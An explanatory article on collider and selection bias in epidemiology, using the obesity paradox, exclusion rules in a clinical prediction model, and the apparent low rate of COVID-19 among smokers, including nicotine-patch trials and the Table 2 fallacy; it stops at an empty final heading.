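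**Negative controls.** Researchers can check for selection bias by looking for associations that shouldn't exist. For example, hay fever makes people cough but presumably doesn't protect them from a virus. If people with hay fever tested positive less often, selection would be a likely reason, and the researchers should distrust a similar result for smoking. The check works only if the control has no effect on the outcome. Even if researchers find no association with hay fever, smoking may still influence selection in ways that hay fever does not.

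### Obesity in people with heart disease

Obesity raises the risk of heart disease, but many studies have found that obese heart patients live longer than thinner ones. Researchers call this the obesity paradox. Van Geloven and colleagues cite it as an example of a selection problem in prediction models, and warn that it is no reason to advise heart patients to gain weight.

Banack and Kaufman (2014), in *The obesity paradox*, found the pattern in a national American survey of 17,636 adults. After adjustment for age, sex, race, education and smoking, obese people were 1.24 times as likely to die during follow-up as other people. Among people with cardiovascular disease, however, obese people were 0.79 times as likely to die (interval 0.68 to 0.91), compared with 1.30 times among those without it.

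Their explanation has the same structure as the birthweight paradox, with cardiovascular disease as the collider. Thinner patients must have the disease for some reason other than obesity, such as a dangerous gene. If that cause is deadlier than obesity, they will die sooner than obese patients, even though obesity does not protect anyone.

To show that selection could be strong enough, Banack and Kaufman divided the risk ratio of 0.79 by a range of values for the fraction in the selection formula. At 0.6, the corrected risk ratio was 1.32. They then argued that the bias could be this large because far fewer than 60% of the people in the survey had cardiovascular disease. That does not follow, because the fraction compares four chances of selection with one another and does not measure how many people are selected. For example, if everybody had the same 5% chance of cardiovascular disease,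 the fraction would be exactly 1.

A more serious problem appears in the appendix, where Banack and Kaufman simulated one world in which obesity harms everyone and another in which it actually protects people with heart disease. Their correction turned the apparent protection into harm in both worlds, so it can't be used to tell which one is real. The hidden factor in the first world also has an extreme effect, since everyone who has it develops heart disease and dies.

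#### Is the bias large enough?

Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, tested how strong the hidden factor would have to be. Their model has four yes-or-no variables: obesity, a chronic disease such as diabetes, early death, and a hidden factor that affects both the disease and death. They assumed that obesity multiplied the odds of death by 2.7. Selection reversed the apparent effect only when obesity and the hidden factor each multiplied the odds of the disease by about 20, and the hidden factor also multiplied the odds of death by about 20. They concluded that a factor this powerful would be hard for researchers to miss.

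However, obesity's measured effect on mortality in the American survey was much smaller than an odds ratio of 2.7, and a smaller effect is easier to reverse. If obesity has no direct effect and each of the three other links multiplies the odds by 2.7, the same model gives an odds ratio of 0.95 among people with the disease. If each link multiplies the odds by 7.4, the odds ratio is 0.72. Selection could therefore produce a paradox of the size that Banack and Kaufman observed without any link multiplying the odds by 20, but it would still require a hidden factor with strong effects, or several weaker ones acting together.

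The bounding formula gives a much lower minimum. If obesity has no effect in people with heart disease, each of the formula's four ratios needs to be only 1.5 for bias to produce a risk ratio of 0.79. The two results are compatible because the bound assumes that the hidden factor is arranged to cause the most bias.

Viallon and Dufournet (2016), in *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?*, replied that Sperrin and colleagues had made a mathematical error. Sperrin and colleagues wanted to know how obesity affected death among people with diabetes. Their derivation treated these people as though they would have had diabetes at any weight, but some would never have developed it if they had been thinner. The "effect of obesity" in this group therefore has at least two meanings:

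- the difference it would make if these people had never been obese, including the cases of diabetes that they would have avoided;
- the difference obesity makes while everyone still has diabetes, known as the controlled direct effect.

The choice matters even with a moderate hidden factor. Suppose obesity multiplies the odds of diabetes by 7.4 and affects death only by causing diabetes, and every other link multiplies the odds by 2.7. Viallon and Dufournet's formulas give an odds ratio of about 0.9 in the data, compared with 1.5 for the first kind of effect and 1 for the second. So if the question is about the first kind, selection can make a clearly harmful exposure look slightly protective.

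For the second question, the original calculation was roughly right. Viallon and Dufournet also found settings in which selection reversed a harmful controlled direct effect, but only when the hidden factor had a very large effect. In a typical setting, the factor raises the risk of early death among thinner people with diabetes from about 9% to 93%. These settings prove that selection alone can cause a paradox, but they are weak evidence that it is the only cause of this one.

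Neither effect exactly matches what a patient considering a diet needs to know. The first is closer if losing weight might cure the diabetes, and the second is closer if it would not. Viallon and Dufournet recommend that researchers specify how patients would lose weight and then run a randomised trial.

#### Evidence from patients

*Does selection bias explain the obesity paradox among individuals with cardiovascular disease?* is a later analysis of the same American survey. It concludes that unmeasured causes of both heart disease and death could be enough to explain the paradox, but this doesn't show that they are the actual explanation, and other studies suggest that more than one process is at work.

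*From bad to worse* (2015) studies a large group of Americans in a long-running heart study. Among those with cardiovascular disease, obese smokers died at 0.89 times the rate of other smokers, while obese non-smokers died at 1.20 times the rate of other non-smokers. Smoking is an obvious candidate for the other cause of disease in thinner patients, and separating smokers from non-smokers removes part of the paradox. But if smoking were the only such cause, the paradox should have disappeared among smokers too. Heavy smoking, or weight loss from lung disease, might explain the rest.

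Weight loss from illness is a rival explanation for the obesity paradox, since people often become thin because they are dying. NYU College of Global Public Health's *"Obesity Paradox" Not Found When Measuring New Cases of Cardiovascular Disease* (2017) reports that obesity gave no survival advantage to people who had just developed the disease. Newly diagnosed patients are still selected for having heart disease, so that selection should affect them as well. The absence of the paradox in this group suggests that something later in the illness, such as wasting, contributes a good deal to it. Selection may still have hidden some of obesity's harm to these patients.

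### Exclusions that depend on the future

Researchers can also create a collider when they decide whom to leave out. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes BERT-LER, a model trained on a database covering about 75 million patients. One of its tasks is to use a year of records up to 1 January 2018 to predict whether a person with mild or moderate asthma will get worse during the following year.

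The researchers excluded anyone who died during the following year or who used a biologic drug that doctors reserve for severe asthma. Both are more likely in people whose asthma is already worse and in people who go on to have serious attacks, so staying in the study is a collider. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could skew the data towards milder cases and weaken the associations with the worst outcomes. They kept the rules because they wanted to study people with mild or moderate asthma who had not taken biologics, and because patients who died would have had no clear outcome for the year.

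Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients have a serious attack, compared with 90 of 900 low-risk patients. The high-risk patients are 4 times as likely to have an attack. If 10 of them start a biologic after their attack and drop out of the data, 90 high-risk patients remain, of whom 30 had an attack. Their measured risk falls from 40% to 33%, and they appear to be only 3.3 times as likely as low-risk patients to have an attack.

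This bias is harder to work around than the bias in the testing example. A clinic can apply a model built on people who took tests to the next people who take one. A doctor who used BERT-LER on 1 January could not know which patients would die or need a biologic by December, and so could not restrict the predictions to patients like those in the data. The usual accuracy check would not reveal the problem, because the test set had the same exclusions. The model's AUC of 0.72 for serious attacks applies only to people who were alive and off biologics a year later.

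A third rule, that patients have nearly continuous health insurance through both years, has the same flaw, although the researchers' warning does not mention it. Many people in the United States get insurance through their jobs, so someone who became too ill to work could have lost cover and dropped out of the data. Du and colleagues suggest that future work could keep patients in the data until they die or start a biologic, and treat those events as competing outcomes. Patients who lose their insurance could likewise stay in the data until their cover ends, but researchers would have to assume that these patients were no more likely to get worse afterwards than similar patients who stayed insured.

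## Smoking and COVID-19: testing the explanations

Most early reports on smoking and COVID-19 compared the share of smokers among patients with the national smoking rate. *Activation of the Cholinergic Anti-Inflammatory Pathway as a Novel Therapeutic Strategy* reports that 12.6% of 1,085 Chinese patients smoked. About 54% of men and 2.6% of women in China smoke. González-Rubio, Navarro-López and colleagues (2020) used these national rates in *Cytokine Release Syndrome (CRS) and Nicotine in COVID-19 Patients* to calculate that five studies of Chinese hospital patients should have included 526 smokers, but the studies included 159.

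The same team then reviewed 18 studies from three countries in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Hospitalised Current Smokers and COVID-19* (2020). Current smokers made up 7.7% of hospital patients in China, 7.6% in Italy and 2.3% in the United States. Compared with national smoking rates, these shares gave an odds ratio of 0.18 for admission (interval 0.14 to 0.23).

Doctors at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris studied 480 people with COVID-19 and posted their results on 22 April 2020, as The Connexion's *French study* reported that week. According to Proto Thema, 4.4% of the 350 inpatients and 5.3% of those sent home smoked regularly. Griffith and colleagues put the rate in the French population at 27%.

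De Lusignan, Dorward and colleagues (2020), in *Risk factors for SARS-CoV-2 among patients in the Oxford Royal College*, used data from English general practices to examine 3,802 test results from late January to early April 2020, of which 587 were positive. Among smokers, 47 of 413 (11.4%) tested positive, compared with 201 of 1,125 non-smokers (17.9%). After adjustment for age, sex, place of residence, other illnesses and several other variables, the odds ratio for smokers was 0.49 (interval 0.34 to 0.71). Former smokers tested positive about as often as non-smokers.

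### Four outcomes

These figures describe different events. Smoking may affect whether a person takes a test, becomes infected, goes to hospital or dies, and it need not affect all four in the same direction. Leaving aside deaths outside hospital, the last three are linked:

chance of dying of COVID-19 = chance of infection × chance of admission if infected × chance of death if admitted

Suppose smokers caught the virus 0.7 times as often as non-smokers, but infected smokers were 1.2 times as likely to need hospital care and, once in hospital, 1.2 times as likely to die. Smokers and non-smokers would then die of COVID-19 about equally often, because 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1. Three accurate studies could therefore differ, with smoking looking protective in a study of infections, dangerous in a study of hospital patients, and unrelated to deaths in a study of the whole population. Which infections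 are recorded also depends on who gets tested.

The Chinese, Italian and American figures combine the first two links, infection and admission. The English odds ratio concerns infection, but only among people who took a test. A much larger English study, *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19*, followed 7,869,534 people, tested or not, through the first wave, from 24 January to 30 April 2020. The hazard ratios below compare smokers with people who had never smoked.

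| Cigarettes a day | Admission | Intensive care | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.64 (0.60–0.69) | 0.31 (0.24–0.40) | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) |
| 10 to 19 | 0.49 (0.41–0.59) | 0.15 (0.06–0.36) | 0.66 (0.48–0.90) |
| 20 or more | 0.61 (0.49–0.74) | 0.35 (0.17–0.74) | 0.77 (0.54–1.09) |

Dividing the ratio for death by the ratio for admission gives between 1.2 and 1.4 in every row. So smokers who reached hospital seem to have died somewhat more often than other hospital patients, although the calculation is rough because some people died at home. The intensive care figures are oddly low by comparison, but doctors decide who gets an intensive care bed and may have offered fewer to people with damaged lungs.

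### The nicotine hypothesis and the patch trials

Several researchers took the low counts as a sign that nicotine protects people, and proposed two mechanisms. First, the virus enters human cells by attaching to ACE2, a protein on their surface, so if nicotine reduces the amount of ACE2, the virus has fewer ways in. Second, nerves restrain the inflammation that kills many patients by acting through the α7 nicotinic receptor on immune cells. The virus may interfere with this receptor, and nicotine, which binds to it, might restore that control.

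The second idea had some support from other diseases, since doctors had tried nicotine patches, gum and enemas for ulcerative colitis. The first had less support, because laboratory studies disagree on whether nicotine and cigarette smoke lower ACE2 or raise it.

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the Paris doctors planned three trials of nicotine patches: one to protect health workers, one to treat patients on ordinary wards and one to treat patients in intensive care. *Nicotine patches in patients on mechanical ventilation for severe COVID-19* (Labro, Tubach and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the third. The trial enrolled 220 people in 18 French intensive care units who had been on a ventilator for less than three days and had not smoked or vaped for at least a year. It randomly assigned them to patches with 14 mg of nicotine a day or identical placebo patches, and neither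 patients nor staff knew which. Two patients withdrew consent. After 28 days, 30 of 106 patients on nicotine and 31 of 112 on placebo had died, 28% in each group.

The trial by Labro and colleagues was too small to establish their conclusion that nicotine has no effect at this stage of the disease. They designed it to detect a fall in deaths from 35% to 20%, and the odds ratio of 1.03 has an interval of 0.57 to 1.87. Since 28% of the placebo group died, that interval is compatible with a death rate on nicotine of about 18% to 42%. The trial also could not show whether nicotine prevents infection, because patients had already been ill for about ten days before going on a ventilator.

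The prevention trial would have tested that. Its registry entry, *Efficacy of Nicotine in Preventing COVID-19 Infection (NICOVID-PREV)* (2020), describes a plan to give 1,633 non-smokers nicotine or placebo patches for 17 weeks and check their blood for new antibodies to the virus. Because everyone would give blood samples, differences in how readily people get tested could not distort the result. The sponsor last updated the entry in February 2021, when the trial was still recruiting, and has posted no results. The Reagan-Udall Foundation lists the trial in hospital patients as completed.

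Observational data were more hopeful. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Andrew Boyd co-author of paper on nicotine use and COVID-19 hospitalization* describes a study of 104,590 American hospital patients in which smokers with a prescription for nicotine patches, lozenges or gum died less often than other smokers. Immortal time bias could produce this result, because a patient who dies on the first day has little time to receive a prescription. Patients also have to be fairly well to chew gum, so those prescribed it may have been less ill to begin with. Nicotine has since been proposed as a treatment for long COVID, but according to the 2026 review *Candidate treatments for long COVID*, the published evidence consists of four people who reported feeling better after a week of patches.

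The tobacco industry is linked to this evidence at one point, through an early meta-analysis titled "Active smoking is not associated with severity of" COVID-19. Reddy, Charles and colleagues (2020) write in *Impact of smoking on coronavirus disease 19 severity* that researchers with tobacco-industry funding helped to circulate it, and that other scientists later found errors in its data and statistics. The errors are the reason to discard it. Discarding it doesn't change the figures on infection, because it was about how ill patients became. The French health ministry paid for the intensive care trial, and the company that supplied the patches had no part in the design or analysis.

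### What each explanation predicts

Selection into testing can distort the association in two ways. *Potential Bias in Assessing the Tobacco/Nicotine—COVID-19 Association* (Berlin, 2022) describes the first, in which smokers take more tests because they cough, as in the invented testing example. This distorts only comparisons with people who tested negative. Infected smokers may also take fewer tests, perhaps because they mistake the illness for their usual cough. Smokers then appear less likely to be infected even when compared with the whole population. Testing everyone should remove both distortions.

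Selection into hospital is a weaker explanation than it seems. Reddy and colleagues argue that studying only hospital patients can make smoking look protective. This problem, known as Berkson's bias, affects comparisons between hospital patients with and without COVID-19, but González-Rubio and colleagues compared hospital patients who had COVID-19 with the populations of entire countries. If smoking makes an infected person more likely to need hospital care, their comparison should have shown a higher smoking rate among the patients than in the general population.

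Poor recording could explain low counts of smokers in any hospital. Berlin and Thomas (2020), in *Does Smoking Protect against Being Hospitalized for COVID-19?*, note that none of the studies in the review confirmed smoking with a laboratory test, and that patients may hide the habit. For poor recording to be the only explanation, the five Chinese studies would have had to miss 70% of the smokers among their patients, which is a lot even for hospitals in an emergency. Records can also err in the other direction. Berlin and Thomas cite an American study in which people with a recorded tobacco-use disorder had 8.2 times the odds of COVID-19. The figure may be this high because doctors record the disorder mainly in people who see them often, and these people may also be more likely to be diagnosed with COVID-19.

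A related error occurs when people stop smoking as they fall ill and tell the hospital that they are former smokers. This would leave too few current smokers and too many former smokers in the patient data. In the English test data, the gap between smokers and non-smokers would close if 33 of the 303 former smokers who tested positive had been current smokers. But the error would have to be absent, or much rarer, among people who tested negative, because errors that are equally common in both groups usually push an odds ratio towards 1.

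Age can distort any comparison with a national smoking rate. The Paris inpatients had a median age of 65, and smokers die younger, so fewer of them reach the ages at which people were most likely to need a hospital. If this is the cause of the association, adjusting for age should shrink it. Differences in contact with other people are harder to adjust for because medical records rarely include them. Health workers, for example, had more exposure to the virus and easier access to tests, so a low smoking rate among them would reduce the share of smokers among recorded cases.

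If smoking prevented infection, the association should persist when everyone takes a test, and we might expect heavier smokers to benefit more. If nicotine were the active ingredient, people who take it without smoking should benefit too.

### Pregnant women under two testing policies

Sweden's testing policies in 2020 created something close to an experiment. During that year, 23 of the 39 delivery hospitals in the country's pregnancy register began to test every woman they admitted for labour or other pregnancy care. Elsewhere, and before admission, women took a test mostly because they had symptoms. *The association between maternal characteristics and SARS-CoV-2 in pregnancy* (Örtqvist, Magnus and colleagues, 2022) compared the two policies among 107,627 Swedish women. It also included 81,195 women from Norway, which never tested all pregnant women.

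| | Smokers among women with a positive test | Smokers in the comparison group | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, selective testing | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.46 (0.31–0.70) |
| Sweden, universal testing | 3.7% | 3.4% | 1.06 (0.72–1.56) |
| Norway, against all other women | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1.01 (0.76–1.35) |
| Norway, against negative tests only | 6.3% | 5.1% | 1.00 (0.74–1.34) |

Smoking looked strongly protective under selective testing in Sweden, but the association disappeared under universal testing. The odds ratio under universal testing was 2.3 times the one under selective testing, with an interval of about 1.3 to 4.0 by a standard calculation, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

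Smoker's cough can't explain the Swedish result either. Sweden had no national record of negative tests, so Örtqvist and colleagues compared women who tested positive with all other women, including those who took no test. Extra negative tests among smokers would not change that comparison. If smoking had no effect on infection, infected smokers must have been about half as likely as infected non-smokers to have a positive test recorded. The Norwegian data fit this explanation, since smokers there were almost as likely as other women to take a test (adjusted odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.88 to 1.01) and the odds ratio for infection was 1. However, the Norwegian testing figure covers all tests, and smokers might still have skipped testing when they had symptoms.

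Selective testing also made some conditions look more strongly linked to infection. Compared with other women, those with gestational diabetes had 1.67 times the odds of a positive test under selective testing but 0.81 times the odds under universal testing. Örtqvist and colleagues suggest that women who had heard they were at risk took more tests.

The universal testing result is based on only 29 smokers who tested positive, and its confidence interval still includes a reduction of about a quarter in the odds of infection. Most women took the test when they arrived to give birth, so it would have missed infections that had cleared months earlier. The two testing policies also covered different hospitals and weeks of the pandemic. Smoking status was recorded in early pregnancy, and some women would have quit after that.

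### Smokers and snus users in Stockholm

Public dental clinics in Stockholm ask their patients about tobacco use. *The Association Between Tobacco Use and Risk of COVID-19 Infection* (Shaaban, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) linked the answers of 418,975 adults to records of COVID-19 from October 2020 to June 2021. The patients had all answered before the pandemic reached the city, so having COVID-19 could not have influenced their answers. Anyone in Sweden could get a test on request by the study period, and 12% of the group had been diagnosed by the end of it.

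Smokers were 0.78 times as likely as people who used no tobacco to be diagnosed with COVID-19 (interval 0.75 to 0.81) and 0.66 times as likely to go to hospital with it (interval 0.55 to 0.80). The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, income, country of birth, living alone and the exposure that came with each person's job. Job exposure matters because 17.5% of smokers had high-exposure jobs, compared with 12.8% of people who used no tobacco. But 29% of smokers lived alone, compared with 20% of people who used no tobacco, and a person who lives alone can't catch the virus from someone in their household.

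Shaaban and colleagues had no data on who took a test. They consider bias from testing unlikely because an earlier study of patients at the same clinics gave similar results for the first wave, when tests were scarce. This is not very reassuring, because if smokers are less inclined to take tests, they would still be tested less often even with free access.

The admissions are better evidence against missed tests. Patients ill enough for a hospital would probably be tested there, even if they had skipped tests at home. If smokers had merely skipped tests for mild illness, their recorded cases would have been more serious, and a larger share would have ended in hospital. Instead, 4.2% of diagnosed smokers were admitted, compared with 4.9% of diagnosed non-users. These percentages are unadjusted, and smokers were about two years younger on average. Shaaban and colleagues also report that when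 they separated admissions from milder cases, the estimates for admission were too imprecise to show an association, which does not fit well with their main result of 0.66.

Snus is a moist tobacco that people hold under the lip, and it delivers a lot of nicotine. Men who used only snus were 1.14 times as likely as non-users to have a COVID-19 diagnosis (interval 1.10 to 1.18), and women 1.08 times (1.02 to 1.13). If nicotine prevented infection, these users should have had fewer diagnoses. Smoke itself could still have some effect, and scientists have suggested nitric oxide as a possible cause. Snus users may also have had more diagnoses because they had more contact with other people or took more tests. If so, differences of a similar size in smokers' habits could explain much of their lower figure.

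There is also slight evidence against a direct effect of smoke. The researchers divided people by when the clinic had last asked about tobacco. More of the smokers last asked in 2015 to 2017 would have quit by 2020 than of those asked more recently, so a protective effect of current smoking should look weaker in the earlier group. The association was, if anything, a little stronger in that group. Perhaps other traits of people who smoke explain it, rather than smoking itself, though the difference was small.

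### Antibody surveys

An infection usually leaves antibodies in the blood for months, so a survey that takes blood from everyone in a school or town can count past infections, including those that were never tested for. Labro and colleagues list an antibody study in the schools of a northern French city among the early research that reported low rates of smokers. This is some evidence that missed tests don't fully explain those low rates.

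Surveys of this kind have their own weaknesses. People choose whether to give blood, and those who suspect a past infection may be more likely to give it, to find out. If smokers produced fewer antibodies than other people or lost them sooner, some infected smokers would be counted as uninfected. Testing for antibodies also doesn't account for differences in contact. If smokers met fewer infected people, fewer of them would have antibodies for that reason alone.

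### Genetic studies

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences to imitate a trial. Some genetic variants make people slightly more likely to start smoking or to smoke heavily. Children receive their variants from their parents more or less by chance, long before they have a job, an income or a cough. Researchers can therefore compare people who carry such variants with people who don't, instead of comparing smokers with non-smokers. In the simplest version,

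effect of smoking = difference in infection between carriers and non-carriers / difference in smoking between them

Suppose that 30% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, and that 5.2% of carriers and 5.0% of non-carriers become infected. Dividing the 0.2-point difference in infection by the 10-point difference in smoking gives 0.02, so smoking would raise the chance of infection by two percentage points.

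The result depends on three assumptions.

- The variants really do change smoking, by enough to measure.
- Nothing else, such as ancestry, is linked to both the variants and infection.
- The variants affect infection only through smoking.

The third causes the most trouble, because the division magnifies small errors. If the variants also made people slightly less careful about infection, and this alone caused the extra 0.2 points, smoking would have no effect but the calculation would still give two points.

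Berlin summarises a 2021 study in which Clift and colleagues applied both an ordinary comparison and the genetic method to UK Biobank data. In the ordinary comparison, current smokers had a similar risk of infection to people who had never smoked, but they went to hospital and died more often. In the genetic analysis, variants for starting to smoke and for smoking heavily were both linked to a higher risk of confirmed infection. Au Yeung and colleagues later reported genetic results in the same direction, using a measure of lifetime smoking.

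These results contradict the idea that smoking prevents infection, but they have two weaknesses. First, Shaaban and colleagues point out that some variants that predict smoking also predict risk-taking, and risk-takers may ignore advice about masks and distancing. That would violate the third assumption and bias the estimate in the direction of the result. Second, the outcome was confirmed infection, which requires a test. If smoking affects who gets tested, so do the variants that predict smoking, and comparing people by their genes does not remove the bias.

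The ordinary comparison in UK Biobank disagrees with the one in Stockholm, possibly in part because its smoking data were old. Participants had described their smoking a median of more than nine years before the pandemic, and many smokers would have quit in that time. Outdated information usually weakens an association, so it could have hidden a modest reduction in risk. It less plausibly explains why smokers had higher rates of admission and death.

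### Pooled estimates

*The association of smoking status with SARS-CoV-2 infection, hospitalisation and mortality* is a living review, which its researchers keep updating as new studies appear. Version 10 (2021) covered 345 studies published or posted by mid-December 2020, and the reviewers judged 52 of them good or fair enough to combine. The risk ratios compare each group with people who had never smoked.

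| Outcome | Current smokers | Former smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.69 (0.58–0.82) | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Admission | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) | 1.18 (1.07–1.31) |
| Severe disease | 1.26 (0.85–1.93) | 1.52 (1.12–2.06) |
| Death | 1.05 (0.77–1.41) | 1.40 (1.20–1.64) |

The estimate for infection was fairly stable over time. Version 7, by Simons, Shahab and colleagues, put it at 0.74 with searches up to August 2020, and Shaaban and colleagues describe the estimate in version 12, from late 2021 or earlier, as similar to their own 0.78. This stability does little to show that the estimate is correct, because the combined figures are unadjusted and pooling would not remove a bias that most of the studies share.

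Results also varied widely between studies. The reviewers report a between-study standard deviation (τ) of 0.36 for infection. If this is on the logarithmic scale, as is usual, the true ratios in different settings would mostly lie between about 0.34 and 1.40. A biological effect of cigarettes should not vary that much from place to place. The variation fits better with differences in the rules about who got tested.

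Former smokers did worse than current smokers on every outcome. Counting people who quit when they fell ill as former smokers would produce this pattern, but so would age and long-standing disease, both common reasons for quitting. Researchers can avoid the problem by combining current and former smokers, as *Smoking is associated with worse outcomes of COVID-19 particularly among younger adults* did for patients who already had the disease. Among 22,939 of these patients, people who had ever smoked had 1.59 times the odds of getting worse (interval 1.33 to 1.89), and in seven smaller studies they had 1.19 times the odds of dying (1.02 to 1.39). Reddy and colleagues' review of 47 studies gave a risk ratio of 1.26 for death in hospital (1.20 to 1.32).

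Smoking can harm patients even if smokers have a lower rate of recorded infection, as the chain of probabilities shows. Multiplying the living review's ratio of 0.69 for infection by its ratio of 1.05 for death gives 0.72 for deaths per head of population, close to the 0.66 to 0.79 in the English study of 7.9 million people. The agreement suggests that both sets of figures reflect the same pattern, whatever its cause. If smokers really did catch the virus less often, index event bias may also have distorted the figures for patients.

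### How much collider bias explains

Collider bias is a good explanation for the English test results. Under the selection formula, the odds ratio would be 0.49 even if smoking had no effect on infection, provided that smoking multiplied an uninfected person's chance of being tested by a factor about twice as large as an infected person's. The practices in the network swabbed patients with symptoms of influenza or other respiratory infections, so a smoker's cough could easily have had that effect.

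The same data can be used to check this explanation, although de Lusignan and colleagues did not present them that way. People with asthma or chronic obstructive lung disease cough too, so if the explanation is right, they should also have tested negative more often than other patients. Instead, 22.5% of patients with chronic respiratory disease tested positive, compared with 14.9% of the others, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.04 (interval 0.72 to 1.50). Lung disease may have raised the risk of infection enough to cancel the bias, or doctors may have tested these patients for other reasons. Still, coughing alone is a less complete explanation than the invented example suggests.

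Collider bias in this form can't explain the comparisons with the whole population. Missed infections could explain them instead, and the Swedish pregnancy data are the best evidence that they do. But missed infections are a poor explanation for the low admission rates in Stockholm and in England, where the health service concentrated its scarce tests on hospitals as the first wave grew. Other possible explanations for those rates include contact with other people and the adjustment for smoking-related disease that the English researchers made in the later steps of their analysis.

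Large population studies therefore still show fewer recorded infections among smokers, roughly a fifth fewer in the Stockholm data. It is unsettled whether smokers actually caught the virus less often. Universal testing suggests no difference but can't exclude one of that size, and the genetic studies suggest a higher risk. The case for nicotine as the cause is even weaker, given the snus results and the failed treatment trial.

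Berlin suggests that the vaccine trials would offer the quickest way to settle the matter, because they followed tens of thousands of people from before they were infected. If the trials had recorded tobacco use, researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers in the placebo groups. Regular blood samples from everyone would reveal infections that went untested. But the trials randomly assigned the vaccine, not smoking, so the researchers would still need to know how many people each participant met.

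## When a risk table adjusts for the consequences of smoking

Selection into testing can't explain every result in which smokers seemed to be safer. In *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) followed 17,278,392 adults in England from 1 February to 6 May 2020, whether or not they had been tested or gone to hospital. The paper is named after a system for analysing general practice records inside the data centre of the company that stores them. The researchers found 10,926 deaths for which the certificate mentioned confirmed or suspected COVID-19.

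COVID-19 killed 24 of every 100,000 current smokers and 45 of every 100,000 people who had never smoked. But the smokers were younger, and the virus mainly killed old people. Among people of the same age and sex, smokers died at 1.14 times the rate of those who had never smoked. When the researchers also adjusted for everything else they had chosen to study, including body mass index, neighbourhood deprivation, blood pressure and more than a dozen medical conditions, the ratio fell to 0.89.

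| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio for current smokers |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 (1.05–1.23) |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 (0.98–1.18) |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 (0.90–1.06) |
| All factors except ethnicity | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) |
| All factors, in people with known ethnicity | 0.93 (0.84–1.02) |

Williamson and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal by adding one variable at a time to the model with age, sex and smoking. Chronic respiratory disease alone accounted for about three fifths of the fall from 1.14 to 0.89, measured on the logarithmic scale. They warned that the fully adjusted figure does not measure the effect of smoking, because smoking causes such disease. The model with only demographic factors comes closer. They concluded that this model does not support the idea that nicotine protects people, and that any harm from current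 smoking was probably small.

### How adjustment hides harm

Suppose 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers are alike in age and everything else, except that 3,000 of the smokers and 1,000 of the non-smokers have lung disease. During an epidemic, 4% of people with lung disease and 1% of people without it die, whether or not they smoke.

Smokers: 3,000 × 4% + 7,000 × 1% = 190 deaths

Non-smokers: 1,000 × 4% + 9,000 × 1% = 130 deaths

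Smoking has caused 60 deaths, and smokers are 1.46 times as likely to die. If a researcher adjusts for lung disease, the risk ratio is exactly 1, and the estimate no longer reflects the 60 deaths. Lung disease is a mediator, like platelet clumping in the aspirin example.

This error comes from the model's formula, not from the choice of people. Williamson and colleagues had records for everyone, so they could undo the adjustment by leaving lung disease out of the model. A researcher with records only of people who took a test can't make up for the missing people by changing the model.

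### How the sign can reverse

Adjusting for a mediator, such as lung disease caused by smoking, can remove smoking's harmful effect from the estimate. But smoking will look protective only if it also lowers the risk by some other route or the comparison has another fault. One possible fault is collider bias, which adjusting for lung disease introduces if an unmeasured factor causes both lung disease and death.

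Suppose that 2,000 people in each group have a hidden weakness, such as lung damage from childhood. It raises the chance of lung disease from 2.5% to 40% in non-smokers and from 22.5% to 60% in smokers, so 1,000 non-smokers and 3,000 smokers still have lung disease. The risk of death is 1% for people with neither the weakness nor lung disease, 4% for people with one of them and 7% for people with both. Smoking still affects the risk of death only by causing lung disease.

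| | Deaths among smokers | Deaths among non-smokers | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lung disease | 156 of 3,000 (5.2%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) | 0.81 |
| Without lung disease | 94 of 7,000 (1.3%) | 126 of 9,000 (1.4%) | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 250 of 10,000 (2.5%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 1.32 |

Smoking kills 60 people in this example too, yet smokers do better in each of the first two rows. Non-smokers rarely get lung disease without the hidden weakness, so 80% of non-smokers with lung disease have the weakness, compared with 40% of smokers with lung disease. Tennant (2020), in the slides *Table 2 Fallacy*, draws the same structure for the English study, with diabetes in place of lung disease.

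The hidden weakness in the example has a very large effect, since it makes lung disease 16 times as common in non-smokers. A smaller effect of this kind is plausible because the study's category of chronic respiratory disease combines chronic obstructive lung disease, which smoking often causes, with cystic fibrosis, bronchiectasis and scarring of the lungs. Non-smokers in this category probably have a different mix of diseases from smokers, and some of those diseases may be more dangerous.

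Results for younger people suggest that adjusting for the consequences of smoking is only part of the explanation. The same team's *Post-publications supplement to Williamson et al.* reports that smokers under 70 had a hazard ratio of 0.86 (0.74–1.00) after adjustment for age and sex alone, and 0.62 (0.53–0.73) after full adjustment. Smoking therefore looked protective in this group even before adjustment for lung disease. The fully adjusted ratio was lowest in people under 40, at 0.29, although only 54 people of that age died, and it rose to 1.08 in people aged 80 or over. Smoking usually takes decades to cause chronic lung disease, so adjusting for lung disease should matter least in young people.

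Part of the fall from 0.86 to 0.62 may be a correction for deprivation. Among people under 70, those in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods died at 2.89 times the rate of those in the least deprived fifth. If deprivation also leads people to smoke, it is a confounder and adjusting for it is right. Young smokers may also have caught the virus less often, or some people may have quit because they were ill, leaving a healthier group of smokers. The English study of 7.9 million people offers some support for the second possibility. When its researchers used smoking status from five years earlier, current smoking was associated with a higher risk of death from COVID-19, though still with fewer admissions.

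That study also analysed people with and without smoking-related disease separately and found similar results in both groups, but separating them is just another way of adjusting for the disease.

### The Table 2 fallacy

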